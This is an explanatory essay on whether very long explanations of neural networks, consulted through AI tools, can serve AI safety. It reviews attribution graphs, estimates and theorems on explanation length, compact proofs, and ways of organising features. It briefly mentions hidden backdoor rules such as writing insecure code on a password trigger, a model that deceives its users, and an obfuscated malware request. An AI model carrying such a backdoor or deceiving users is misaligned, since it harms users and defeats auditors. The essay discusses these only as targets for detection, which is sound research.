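# Long Explanations of Neural Networks, Queried by AI: Are They Enough for Safety?

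## What counts as an explanation of a neural network, and when is it long but navigable?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce more text. No programmer writes the rules they follow, so their developers mostly do not know how a model gets from a question to an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by analysing the internal parts of trained networks. Safety is one of its main motives, because someone who understood how a model works inside might spot a dangerous tendency before it showed in the model's behaviour.

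An explanation of a neural network can be too long for anyone to read. In 2025, a team at the AI company Anthropic split part of the internal activity of one small commercial model into 30 million patterns. Describing each pattern in ten words would take 300 million words, and that would not cover how the patterns interact. Whether anyone needs to read it all depends on what an explanation of a network should be and what it is for.

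### Why neurons make poor units

A trained model uses two kinds of numbers, parameters and activations. Parameters are learned during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. A large model has many billions of them. Activations are temporary values that the model computes for a single input. The input arrives as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers that each add something to it. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another. Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, process the information at each position with banks of simple units called neurons, which each output a single number. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

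In one sense, a network's parameters and arithmetic are already a complete explanation of it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that researchers know essentially everything about a network at this level and still cannot say why it behaves as it does. The paper argues that an explanation must compress, using regularities to give a shorter description from which someone could reproduce the observations or predict new ones. Compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach practical goals such as controlling it. That definition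 does not limit how long the knowledge may be or require that one person could hold all of it in mind.

Describing a language model neuron by neuron works badly because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The commonly suspected cause is superposition, in which a model that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. There is room for the extra concepts if each is a direction in the space of activations. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The resulting overlaps do little harm to the model so long as few concepts are active at once, but they make its neurons much harder to interpret.

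### How researchers recover features

A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network trained to undo the mixing. Its first half, the encoder, turns the model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, approximately rebuilds the original activations from the nonzero entries. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many entries at once. Each entry is a feature, a pattern that often stands for something recognisable, such as "Texas" or "text in French". To label a feature, a person or, more recently, another AI model looks at the passages of text on which it is most active.

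An autoencoder shows what a model represents at some point but not what the model does next. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for the MLP's computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The MLP output at layer ℓ is approximately the sum, over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ, of the feature activations at ℓ′ multiplied by a decoder matrix from ℓ′ to ℓ. Their largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token, and left a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. People outside the companies that build such tools can now use some of them too. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, hosts autoencoders and transcoders that Google DeepMind made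 for its Gemma 3 models.

The length of an explanation depends partly on the units an investigator picks. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. The apparent single feature for saying "during" is a family of narrower ones. Larger transcoders capture more of the model, but their features tend to be narrower still. Investigators can also use raw neurons instead of learned features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) acknowledges that raw neurons tend to be less interpretable, but uses them to repeat one of Anthropic's case studies, with analogous results.

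### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A circuit is a set of features or components, and the connections between them, that together carry out one task. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a well-known example. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised the sentence, or it might have inferred that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

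To find out, they built an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features influenced other features and the output on this one prompt. They replaced the model's MLP neurons with transcoder features and added "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, to supply whatever original activity the features failed to reproduce. They also froze the attention patterns at their values on that prompt. With those patterns frozen, one feature's influence on another is the source feature's activation times a fixed weight, and the influences on a feature add up to its total input.

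The raw graph for a short prompt can have millions of connections. Automatic pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth, but the pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. So the researchers grouped related features by hand into supernodes. The "Texas" supernode, for instance, contains several features for different Texas-related contexts, none specific to Dallas or Austin. One feature that is active on landmarks in central Texas belongs to the "say Austin" supernode because it pushes the output towards the word "Austin". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary of the work, puts the human effort at a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words.

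The finished diagram is small. The Dallas features activate the Texas features. In parallel, the features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes saying the name of some capital. The Texas group and the "say a capital" group together raise the probability of "Austin", both directly and through the "say Austin" features. So the model reasons in two steps, but it also has a shortcut, a direct connection from the Dallas features to the "say Austin" features that skips Texas.

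A diagram of the substitute network is only a hypothesis about the real one, so the researchers tested it by intervening on the original model. They fixed their labels and groupings before measuring the results. When they suppressed the Dallas features, activity in the Texas features fell, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. Then they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports a 97% probability of "Sacramento" after this swap. Georgia's features gave "Atlanta" at 78%, and the Byzantine Empire's gave "Constantinople" at 93%, though the Byzantine swap needed an intervention four times as strong, perhaps because an empire fits less naturally into a circuit for US states. These results are good evidence that the Texas step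 is real. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reported the same two steps, and the same kind of shortcut, in Google's much weaker Gemma-2 2B.

### What the graph leaves out

Attribution graphs leave out a good deal, and some of it matters for safety. Because the method freezes attention, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph attributed the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but it did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct, which was the part that needed explaining. Tools have since started to fill this gap. In 2026, Neuronpedia announced one from the OpenMOSS team that also traces attention.

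Error nodes are a worse problem, because they are concentrated where an auditor would most want an explanation. In one test, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the cause of the refusal. Graphs also show only active features, although an inactive one can be decisive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model made something up requires explaining why those features were off, but a standard graph does not show them.

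Attribution graphs are also limited in scope. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe them as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model does addition in general. Similarly, the Dallas graph does not show how the model stores facts in general. The published cases are also the successful ones. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

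### Coverage and faithfulness

One common measure of an explanation is its coverage, the share of a model's performance that it accounts for. Researchers usually measure coverage by replacing parts of the model with what the explanation says they do, then testing how much performance remains. Ameisen and colleagues ran this test on a small 18-layer research model, using only prompts that the model got right with less than 80% confidence, to exclude easy ones. They replaced all the MLP neurons with transcoder features and left out error nodes, which would have restored what the features missed. The substitute model predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. They also use more lenient scores for single graphs, such as the completeness score, which gives partial credit for the share of important inputs that come from features rather than error nodes.

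That score shows how much is lost when an explanation is shortened. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes scored 0.87. Cutting the graph to 55 nodes lowered the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27, about as many as a person can take in at one sitting, lowered it to 0.58.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model does internally. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish it from agreement on outputs. An explanation that predicts the model's outputs is behaviourally faithful. To be what they call "explanatorily faithful", its intermediate steps must also closely match the model's activations, layer by layer, over a stated range of inputs. For example, when asked how it got 95 from 36 + 59, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That method always gives the right answer, but Anthropic's researchers found that the model instead uses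 two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that works out its last digit.

High coverage does not guarantee faithfulness. The substitute network behind an attribution graph includes error nodes that make its output match the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two networks share a mechanism. A more informative test is to disturb both networks in the same way and compare the effects. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, the effects agreed fairly well one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean effects in exactly the same direction), but the discrepancies compounded over further layers. Larger transcoders seemed to do slightly worse, so a longer explanation may not be a more faithful one.

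### Short, readable, organised, answerable

People who call a network "understandable" may mean that its explanation is short, that each part of the explanation can be understood on its own, that it is organised so a reader with a question can find the relevant part, or that someone can query it through a tool and get a correct answer.

Something can easily have some of these properties without the others. A compressed file is short but unreadable. In a list of 30 million well-labelled features in random order, each entry would be readable, but the list as a whole would be unusable. A good national law code is organised and readable but long. A tool that ran fresh experiments on a model for every question might answer reliably without a written explanation. The Dallas diagram is so persuasive because it is short and readable, but it covers only one sentence.

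There are three positions on what safety requires, depending on which of these properties one insists on. The most demanding is that a person must be able to read and understand the explanation, which in practice means it has to be short as well as readable. The best argument for this position is that readers notice things they did not think to ask about. Anthropic's researchers set out to show that Claude does not plan its rhymes ahead, looked at the graph, and found that it does. Someone who only receives answers is less likely to be surprised in this way, and has to trust whatever produced the answers. The drawback, as the acronym graphs show, is that an explanation short enough to hold in mind leaves out a large part of the computation, and nothing guarantees that the missing part is harmless.

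A second position drops the requirement that an explanation be short but keeps the others. The explanation can be enormous if it is navigable, meaning that it is modular or hierarchical, so a reader can start from an overview and go down to the part that matters without reading the rest. Ameisen and colleagues lean toward this position when they call for features at several levels of abstraction instead of today's flat lists. A navigable explanation needs parts that make sense on their own, and whether networks contain such parts is an open empirical question. The team found no automatic method of grouping features that covered all the cases they needed, and the right grouping changed with the prompt. The connections between features are also hard to organize, because features that are never active together can still have large weights between them.

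The third position requires only answers on demand. The account may be as large as the model, or may never be written down, so long as an AI system can consult it and reply reliably. This is a queried explanation, and the AI system that writes or searches it is the explainer. An account as large as the model hardly counts as an explanation by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard, because it compresses nothing, but it could count by Sharkey and colleagues' standard if it lets people predict and control the model. People may also not be the right readers. Ameisen and colleagues made numerous labelling mistakes when they worked from text examples alone, even for two-digit addition, where they could check every case, and they expected the many shades of refusal to be much harder. They remark in passing that it may one day be enough for AI to be able to interpret the features. That would work only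 if the AI's answers were reliable and somebody asked the right question.

All this rests on an assumption that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems; in its weak form, they can understand most of it. The alternative is that models rely on "alien concepts", which matter to the computation but which no effort or translation could put into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the principle as a conjecture, offer no argument for its truth, and hold that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed without it. Even the strong form allows people unlimited time, memory aids and other cognitive tools, so it is compatible with a navigable explanation of any length. The demand for a short account also assumes that the important parts are few. The third position requires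 less than explanatory optimism. It allows for alien concepts if the explainer can handle them and if the answers that matter, such as whether a model is deceiving its users, can still be put in words that people understand.

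## How long would a complete explanation of a large model be?

Nobody has written a complete explanation of a large language model, so we have only estimates of its length and theorems about what any such explanation must contain. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made two rough estimates in comments on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety.

### Greenblatt's two estimates

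Greenblatt made the first estimate in August 2023, in a comment on Charbel-Raphaël's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), an essay arguing that interpretability research does little for safety. In Greenblatt's description of very ambitious success, researchers could pick almost any part of a model at random and understand it in isolation, then piece the parts together and query the result. Greenblatt guessed that an explanation of all the parts would be at most 1,000 times shorter, in bits, than the model. It could be shorter because it would rely on concepts readers already know, such as "Texas", without having to describe them. For a model with a trillion parameters, at ten bits a word, Greenblatt calculated a minimum of 100 million words, or 200,000 pages.

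That calculation gives 100 million words only if each of the trillion parameters counts as one bit before dividing by 1,000 and then by ten, an assumption that is left unstated. Models commonly use 16 bits per parameter, or 8 after compression. The same calculation gives 800 million words at 8 bits and 1.6 billion at 16. Someone could defend the 100 million figure by arguing that a parameter carries much less information than its storage format allows, but Greenblatt did not make that argument.

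The second estimate comes from Greenblatt's reply to Lee Sharkey's *Sparsify* (2024), a research agenda built around sparse autoencoders. Greenblatt wrote that there are good reasons, even before looking at evidence, to doubt that a full explanation can be much smaller than the network. If so, a 10-terabyte model would need an explanation of about 10 terabytes, as long as 10 million copies of *Moby-Dick*. Using human concepts might shorten it 100-fold, to 100,000 copies.

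Ten terabytes is 80 trillion bits, enough to store five trillion parameters at 16 bits each. The table below shows both estimates, assuming ten bits per word and a person who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

| Model | Assumed saving | Length in words | Reading time | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 1 bit each | 1,000-fold | 100 million | 6,700 hours | 3 |
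| 1 trillion parameters, 8 bits each | 1,000-fold | 800 million | 53,000 hours | 27 |
| 1 trillion parameters, 16 bits each | 1,000-fold | 1.6 billion | 107,000 hours | 53 |
| 10 terabytes | 1,000-fold | 8 billion | 530,000 hours | 270 |
| 10 terabytes | 100-fold | 80 billion | 5.3 million hours | 2,700 |

The estimate in the last row would fall to about 17 billion words if the manual were an ordinary text file, because plain text uses about 48 bits for a five-letter word and a space. Even then, the estimates would differ by a factor of more than a hundred, mostly because of two guesses: how much human concepts shorten the manual and how much information a parameter holds. The lowest estimate is probably too low, since ten-word labels for Anthropic's 30 million features would already be three times as long.

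A hundred people could split the shortest version and finish in under two weeks, but each would have read one percent of it. No organisation that relies on human readers could finish the longer versions.

When Sharkey asked whether AI systems could do most of the work, Greenblatt agreed that this was plausible and probably necessary. The manual might also exist only implicitly, with each part written when someone asks for it, which is effectively a queried explanation. Greenblatt complained that researchers who call their descriptions "short" or "sparse" can give the impression that the total will be small. Both estimates assume a nearly complete account, and Sharkey replied that some uses, such as auditing for deception, might require explaining only a tiny fraction of the network.

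### What description length measures

Description length is the amount of information needed to write a description down. In *Sparsify*, Sharkey treats interpretability as a trade-off between description length and accuracy, and counts two kinds of length separately. The mathematical length is the number of objects a method breaks the network into, and the semantic length is the number of words or concepts needed to describe what those objects do.

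It is not obvious that sparse autoencoders shorten the explanation. Another commenter on Sharkey's post pointed out that an autoencoder adds features and loses some of the model's performance. If losing performance is acceptable, training a smaller model could also give a shorter description. Only a few features are active on a given input, but a dictionary large enough to have a separate feature for each input could have just one active at a time and would explain nothing.

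Sharkey answered that an explanation should describe how the network behaves on a whole dataset. In superposition, a network can perform different computations depending on which features are active. A full record of what it does on every input is therefore much larger than the network itself, and a description longer than the network might still compress that record. If a new input combines circuits that have already been described, the description hardly has to grow. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on defining "parts" and when a part is "active", and Sharkey admitted to having no formal definition. In episode *41* of AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI safety research, Sharkey discussed a later method that splits up a network's parameters instead of its activations and aims to minimise "mechanistic description length".

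### Why an exact explanation cannot be very short

The Kolmogorov complexity of a behaviour is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. This measure of length does not depend on any choice of parts.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation with a lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model must disagree with the model on at least one input. If the explanation agreed with the model on every input, the two would be the same function and would have the same Kolmogorov complexity.

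A 2026 paper, *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain*, extends this to explanations that have to stand alone. A stand-alone explanation takes inputs, produces outputs and contains everything a checker needs to verify it without access to the original model. The behaviour to be explained is a finite list of inputs with the model's outputs. The proof works by turning the explanation into a simulator. Suppose E is the explanation, with all its supporting parts, and S is a fixed program that runs explanations of this kind. Together, S and E reproduce the model's outputs, so they form a program with the model's behaviour. They cannot be shorter than the shortest such program, whose length is K:

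|E| + |S| ≥ K, and therefore |E| ≥ K − |S|.

The length of S is the same whatever model E explains, so for a complicated model it hardly matters.

The more useful part of the paper is its call for researchers to report "the whole ledger", meaning every component that someone would need to run the explanation, including those that usually go unmentioned. To apply a short rule such as "when asked for a state's capital, look up the state and name its capital" to real text, one needs four other components, any of which could be longer than the rule: a decoder that recognises the question and the state, a selector that marks out the inputs to which the rule applies, a list of corrections for the cases the rule gets wrong, and a certificate that lets someone else check the whole package.

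To use a feature dictionary as an explanation, a reader would need the encoder that detects the features as well as their labels. The encoder holds a list of numbers for each feature, so with 30 million features and 1,000 numbers per list, it would hold 30 billion numbers. In the paper's experiments on a variety of models, explanations were much larger than they appeared once omitted parts such as the encoder were counted.

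The theorem still does not show that an explanation must be about as long as the network. The lower limit is K, the length of the shortest program with the same behaviour, and a network can be far longer than that. If someone trained a billion-parameter network to repeat its input, the shortest equivalent program would be one line. No general method exists for computing K, and nobody knows its value for a large language model. Greenblatt's second estimate therefore also depends on the assumption that training leaves little redundancy in the parameters. The commenter who questioned Sharkey's claims about length suspected that the shortest program with a network's performance would be much more efficient than the network and look nothing like it. Such a program might also be unreadable, and a readable explanation would then have to be longer than K, perhaps much longer.

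### The quadrilemma

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) also consider the model's performance. They prove that four things cannot all hold at once, which they call a quadrilemma: the model works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is completely faithful, and the explanation is short. Since people can only interpret a short explanation, they conclude that a good model of a complex world cannot have an explanation that is both interpretable and completely faithful.

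Their central inequality concerns a single prompt x and answer y:

−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Q(y|x) is the probability the model gives that answer, so the first term is small when the model performs well. The explanation e covers the model's behaviour on this prompt, |e| is its length in characters, and L is the maximum number of bits per character. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that turns the prompt into the answer, and c is a constant that does not depend on the model, prompt or answer.

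The intuition for the inequality comes from data compression. Anyone with a completely faithful explanation can compute the model's probabilities and use them, with standard coding methods, to store the answer in about −log Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and the stored answer together make a program that produces the answer from the prompt, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest such program. The remaining term on the left accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends. The result also applies to explanations of a model's internals, because one can treat the internal values as part of the output.

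For a chatbot, the inequality requires only a short explanation of any one answer. A program can always produce an answer by containing it word for word, so C(y|x) can exceed the answer's own length only by a constant. The minimum explanation length that the inequality implies for a 500-word answer therefore can't be much more than 500 words. Suzuki and Wang add that an explanation of the whole model must be at least about as long as the longest explanation needed for any single prompt. When the outputs are ordinary pieces of text, that minimum is still far below 100 million words. The theorem shows that the conflict exists, but not that it is anywhere near as large as Greenblatt's estimates suggest.

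Suzuki and Wang use reading speed to argue that excessive length rules out interpretability. At 238 words a minute, a person reading day and night would read about 4 billion bits a year. A model with 7 billion parameters, small by 2026 standards, takes up 28 billion bits even at 4 bits per parameter, which would take seven years to read at that rate. The world record for memorising digits of pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

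Suzuki and Wang also consider the objection that a long explanation might be interpretable if it is regular, like the string "01" repeated a million times. They reply that a short program can produce any text that regular, so a short explanation would also exist, and the theorem has already ruled that out. This reply covers repetitive texts but not encyclopedias, which are a more relevant kind of long document. An encyclopedia contains too many unrelated facts to reduce to a few lines, and few people will read one through, yet readers understand its articles and find the ones they need. Suzuki and Wang assume that nothing too long to read whole can be interpretable. Someone who thinks a navigable explanation is enough rejects that assumption and can still accept the theorem.

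### Explanations that the theorems do not cover

The theorems apply to exact explanations. For Suzuki and Wang, a completely faithful explanation must let someone calculate the model's output probabilities to any precision, so an explanation that was always off by a millionth would not qualify. They leave incomplete faithfulness to future work. They advise explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application, and designing AI governance on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete.

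An approximate explanation can be much shorter than K, but adding a list of all its errors would make it exact, so the explanation and the list together must be about as long as K or longer. If K were a billion bits and the explanation were 100 million, a complete list of corrections would need roughly 900 million more. Most of that might be harmless detail, such as the model's exact choice between two synonyms. But a rule like "write insecure code if the prompt contains this password" takes very few bits, so an explanation could be nearly complete by length and still omit it.

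An explanation of one behaviour escapes the limit only when the behaviour is easy to specify. In the ledger used in *Verifiable Explanations*, a local explanation saves space if its selector, the description of which prompts it covers, is simple. "Prompts that ask for a state capital" is a fairly simple selector, but "prompts on which the model would try to mislead the user" could be as complicated as anything in the model.

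The stand-alone condition matters most for safety work. A developer or auditor can normally run the model, so the explanation does not need to reproduce its outputs. It can point to a feature in the model and describe its role without recording the numbers that define it. The Dallas diagram worked this way, since Anthropic's researchers tested it by intervening on the original model. The 2026 theorem sets no minimum length for such explanations. It is relevant only to someone who has to judge a model from documents alone, as an outside regulator might, and who wants an exact account.

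### Compact proofs

Another participant in the discussion of Sharkey's post suggested treating a formal proof as an explanation, since proofs have a measurable length and come with a guarantee. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on models small enough to check completely, which let them measure how much certainty is lost when a proof is shorter.

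Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers, each with a single attention layer and no MLPs, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. They use a simple mechanism. Each model pays more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times more for each increase of one, and copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers barely matters, and accuracy did not fall when the researchers deleted the part of the attention calculation that depends on position.

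Each proof combines a program that calculates a number from a model's parameters with a general argument, written by people, that for any model of this type, this number can't exceed the model's true accuracy. Running the program accounts for nearly all of a proof's length, so the researchers measured length by the number of arithmetic operations. They tried 102 strategies that relied to different degrees on their understanding of the mechanism.

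The longest proof treats the model as a black box and runs it on every input. A much shorter one separates the attention and copying steps and checks only certain simplified lists, with at most three different numbers in each. This is enough because these models have a mathematical property that guarantees that if they are right on the simplified lists, they are also right on the more varied lists made from the same numbers. The shortest proofs also use the fact that attention rises steadily with the size of the number. They assume the worst case for all the small numbers that might appear next to the largest one, instead of checking each separately.

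| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | about 140 trillion (2⁴⁷) | 99.9% |
| Check only the simplified lists | about 34 million (2²⁵) | 95.3% |
| Use the full account of the mechanism | about 2 million (2²¹) | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | about 2 million (2²¹) | 34.9% |

The first piece of understanding makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next step shortens the proof only 16-fold and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. The last row leaves out a refinement based on the fact that some parts of the model hardly vary. Adding it doubles the guarantee and keeps the proof about the same length. Some other short proofs guarantee an accuracy of almost zero.

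The models' accuracy is the same in every row. The guarantee falls because a proof has to assume that the parts it does not explain take whatever values would do the most damage, whereas ordinary coverage tests remove those parts or replace them with something neutral. Gross and colleagues also found that better explanations give better guarantees at the same length. Several of their short proofs treat the attention calculation as depending only on the size of the number, and across the 151 models these proofs gave tighter guarantees where that simplification was closer to the truth.

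Even so, small errors were enough to ruin some proofs. These models compute attention by multiplying several matrices together. A one-dimensional summary of the final product is very accurate, because its main component is about 620 times as large as the next. But when the researchers summarised each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. The errors do not combine that way, but the researchers could only show this by multiplying the matrices out in full, which makes the proof long again. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why random errors don't build up from one layer to the next. If they are right, a guaranteed explanation of a deep network would have to include a great deal of meaningless detail.

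This result is about toy models, and it measures length in arithmetic operations instead of words. It is relevant to long explanations because people checked a general argument of ordinary length, while a computer carried out the 34 million operations that nobody would want to read. According to the paper, the proofs had not led to any qualitatively new insight into the models, and the researchers had to understand the mechanism before they could write the proofs.

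*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a general way to score explanations for accuracy and simplicity together, and cites further work on the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded the original project, handled accumulating errors differently. For the same task of finding the largest number, it roughly followed the reasoning of the 95.3% proof but estimated the typical size of the errors instead of assuming the worst. Its estimates were much closer to the models' true accuracy, but they are not guarantees and could miss a flaw that someone had deliberately made atypical.

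## Can a very long explanation be organised so that readers find their way?

Readers can find their way around an encyclopedia because each article covers one subject, the articles come in a known order, and they refer to one another. Lists of a network's features have little of this structure so far. On Neuronpedia, visitors can search the labels of a model's features, or enter a text and see which features respond to it. This helps people who already know what to look for, but it doesn't show which features work together or where to start. It is hard to see how anyone could add that information unless the network has some order of its own.

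### A database with structure

In *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal essay, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah (2023) argued that neural networks are probably organised in a way that makes them understandable despite their size. He compared a network to a large database, which people can understand because it is structured. Nobody could study every possible pattern of activations in a network, but people can study its features one at a time. If there turn out to be too many features as well, Olah hoped for a similar solution, which would be to find an organisation among the features.

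The simplest kind of organisation is a family of features that do the same job for different values of some variable. For example, an image-recognition network may have detectors for one shape at many angles. The weights connecting them to other families vary regularly with the angle, so a single description can cover all of their circuits. Anthropic researchers have also seen language-model neurons that respond to a particular token in a particular language. If a model had such features for each of 1,000 tokens in each of 20 languages, a reader would need one entry, a list of the tokens and a list of the languages instead of 20,000 entries.

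Related features might also connect more strongly to each other than to unrelated ones, in which case readers could use the network's weights to group features and find their way among them. Finally, the network might contain units much larger than circuits, comparable to the organs of a body, which would give readers an overview to start from.

Olah calls all this speculative. Most of the essay's examples come from image-recognition networks, because superposition hides such structure in language models. To limit interference, a network does best to store features far apart if they are often active together, which makes its layout a poor guide to which features are related.

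There is some newer evidence for families, but it too comes from vision models. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Dan Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a "rabbit" feature that takes up a few dimensions instead of one, with the ears in one part of that space and the face in another. An index could list this feature as one entry, with coordinates for its parts.

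### Branches in vision models

The best evidence for larger units is from networks whose designers split some layers into branches, which cannot exchange information until they rejoin. Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, looked at where features ended up in InceptionV1, an image classifier. In one layer, all 30 features related to curves were in a single branch that held 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. The odds of this happening by chance are less than one in 10²⁰. In the layer before it, all nine features that distinguish colour from black and white were in a branch with 32 of the 256 neurons.

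The same divisions also tend to recur. The designers of AlexNet, an influential early image classifier, split its first two layers in half so that they could train it on two processors. One half of the first layer developed black-and-white edge detectors and the other developed colour detectors. The same division appears when people retrain AlexNet, in other networks with a similar split, and with other sets of photographs.

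At least in early layers, a network's neurons can be organised by the kind of feature they handle even if nobody has built separate branches for them. Voss and colleagues tested this by analysing the weights between two early layers of InceptionV1 that have no branches, looking for the main ways in which neurons differ in what they connect to. The biggest difference was between colour and black and white, as in AlexNet's branches. The second appeared to be between fine and coarse patterns.

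The pattern is much weaker elsewhere. In AlexNet's later layers, Voss and colleagues saw dozens of small clusters and could not be confident that they were more than noise. Olah suspects superposition. Bozoukov's *Uncovering Branch-specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* gives some support for this, using autoencoders to find examples of specialised branches in later layers of InceptionV1.

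However, separate compartments do not guarantee separate functions. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* found that, in toy networks, dividing the structure generally produced a division of labour only when the structural division was extreme. Specialisation also required an environment whose features were meaningfully separable. Grammar, facts and intentions may not be as easy to separate as colour and shape.

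### Groups of neurons in a language model

Neurons are an obvious place to look for order in a language model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traced circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. One task was to match a verb to its subject, as in "the parents are". With all but about 200 MLP neurons held at their average activity, the model preferred the right form of the verb almost as strongly as before. Preserving just over 80% of that preference needed about 100,000 connections.

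On a version of the Dallas question, automatic tracing returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and these fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found in Claude. Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's answer as its label suggested, except for the "state" group. If different models share the same groups, much of the work of indexing one model could carry over to the next, as Olah hoped. But the researchers knew Anthropic's result when they chose the 23 neurons, so the match is weaker evidence of this than it looks. They also concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for principled ways of clustering them, which AI tools have begun to do.

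Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, tried to find such clusters throughout the same model without deciding in advance what each cluster should do. They ran ten million passages through the model and recorded which five neurons in each layer most influenced the next token. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than chance would predict, and used a standard algorithm to divide the linked neurons into groups at six levels of fineness, producing thousands of groups.

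A group counted as explaining part of a prediction only if it passed causal tests on new passages. Removing it had to change the prediction substantially, and keeping it while removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers had to leave the prediction mostly intact. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, promotes, after "an", words that begin with a vowel. Removing the six changed the probability of the model's first choice by 0.42 on average. Keeping only these six and four others that are nearly always active, and removing the remaining 86,006 neurons in those layers, changed it by only 0.08.

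Few predictions can be explained this neatly. Shilov and colleagues used groups of up to 128 neurons and could explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new passages, compared with 3% for a random baseline. They could explain twelve or more of the model's 32 layers on only 3.3% of passages. Most of what the groups do is also routine. According to an AI model's rough classification, 42% of them complete common phrases such as "each other", while less than 4% retrieve information or compute something, which would usually matter more to an auditor.

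Some of the gaps may be due to the method, which looks only at the last token of each passage and assigns every neuron to a single group at each of six levels, from coarse to fine. The groups don't form a hierarchy, because Shilov and colleagues pooled those from all six levels into one collection instead of nesting the small ones inside the large ones.

### Splitting up the parameters

Neurons and features may simply be the wrong entries for an index. Parameter decomposition looks for parts in the network's weights instead, on the reasoning, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes it, that training writes a network's mechanisms into its weights. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research developed the first version, which appeared in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). Each component in that version was as large as the whole network, so the method needed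 a great deal of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made it cheaper by splitting each weight matrix W into very simple matrices:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each term, or subcomponent, detects one direction in the incoming activations (V) and adds one direction to the output (U). There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that are in superposition.

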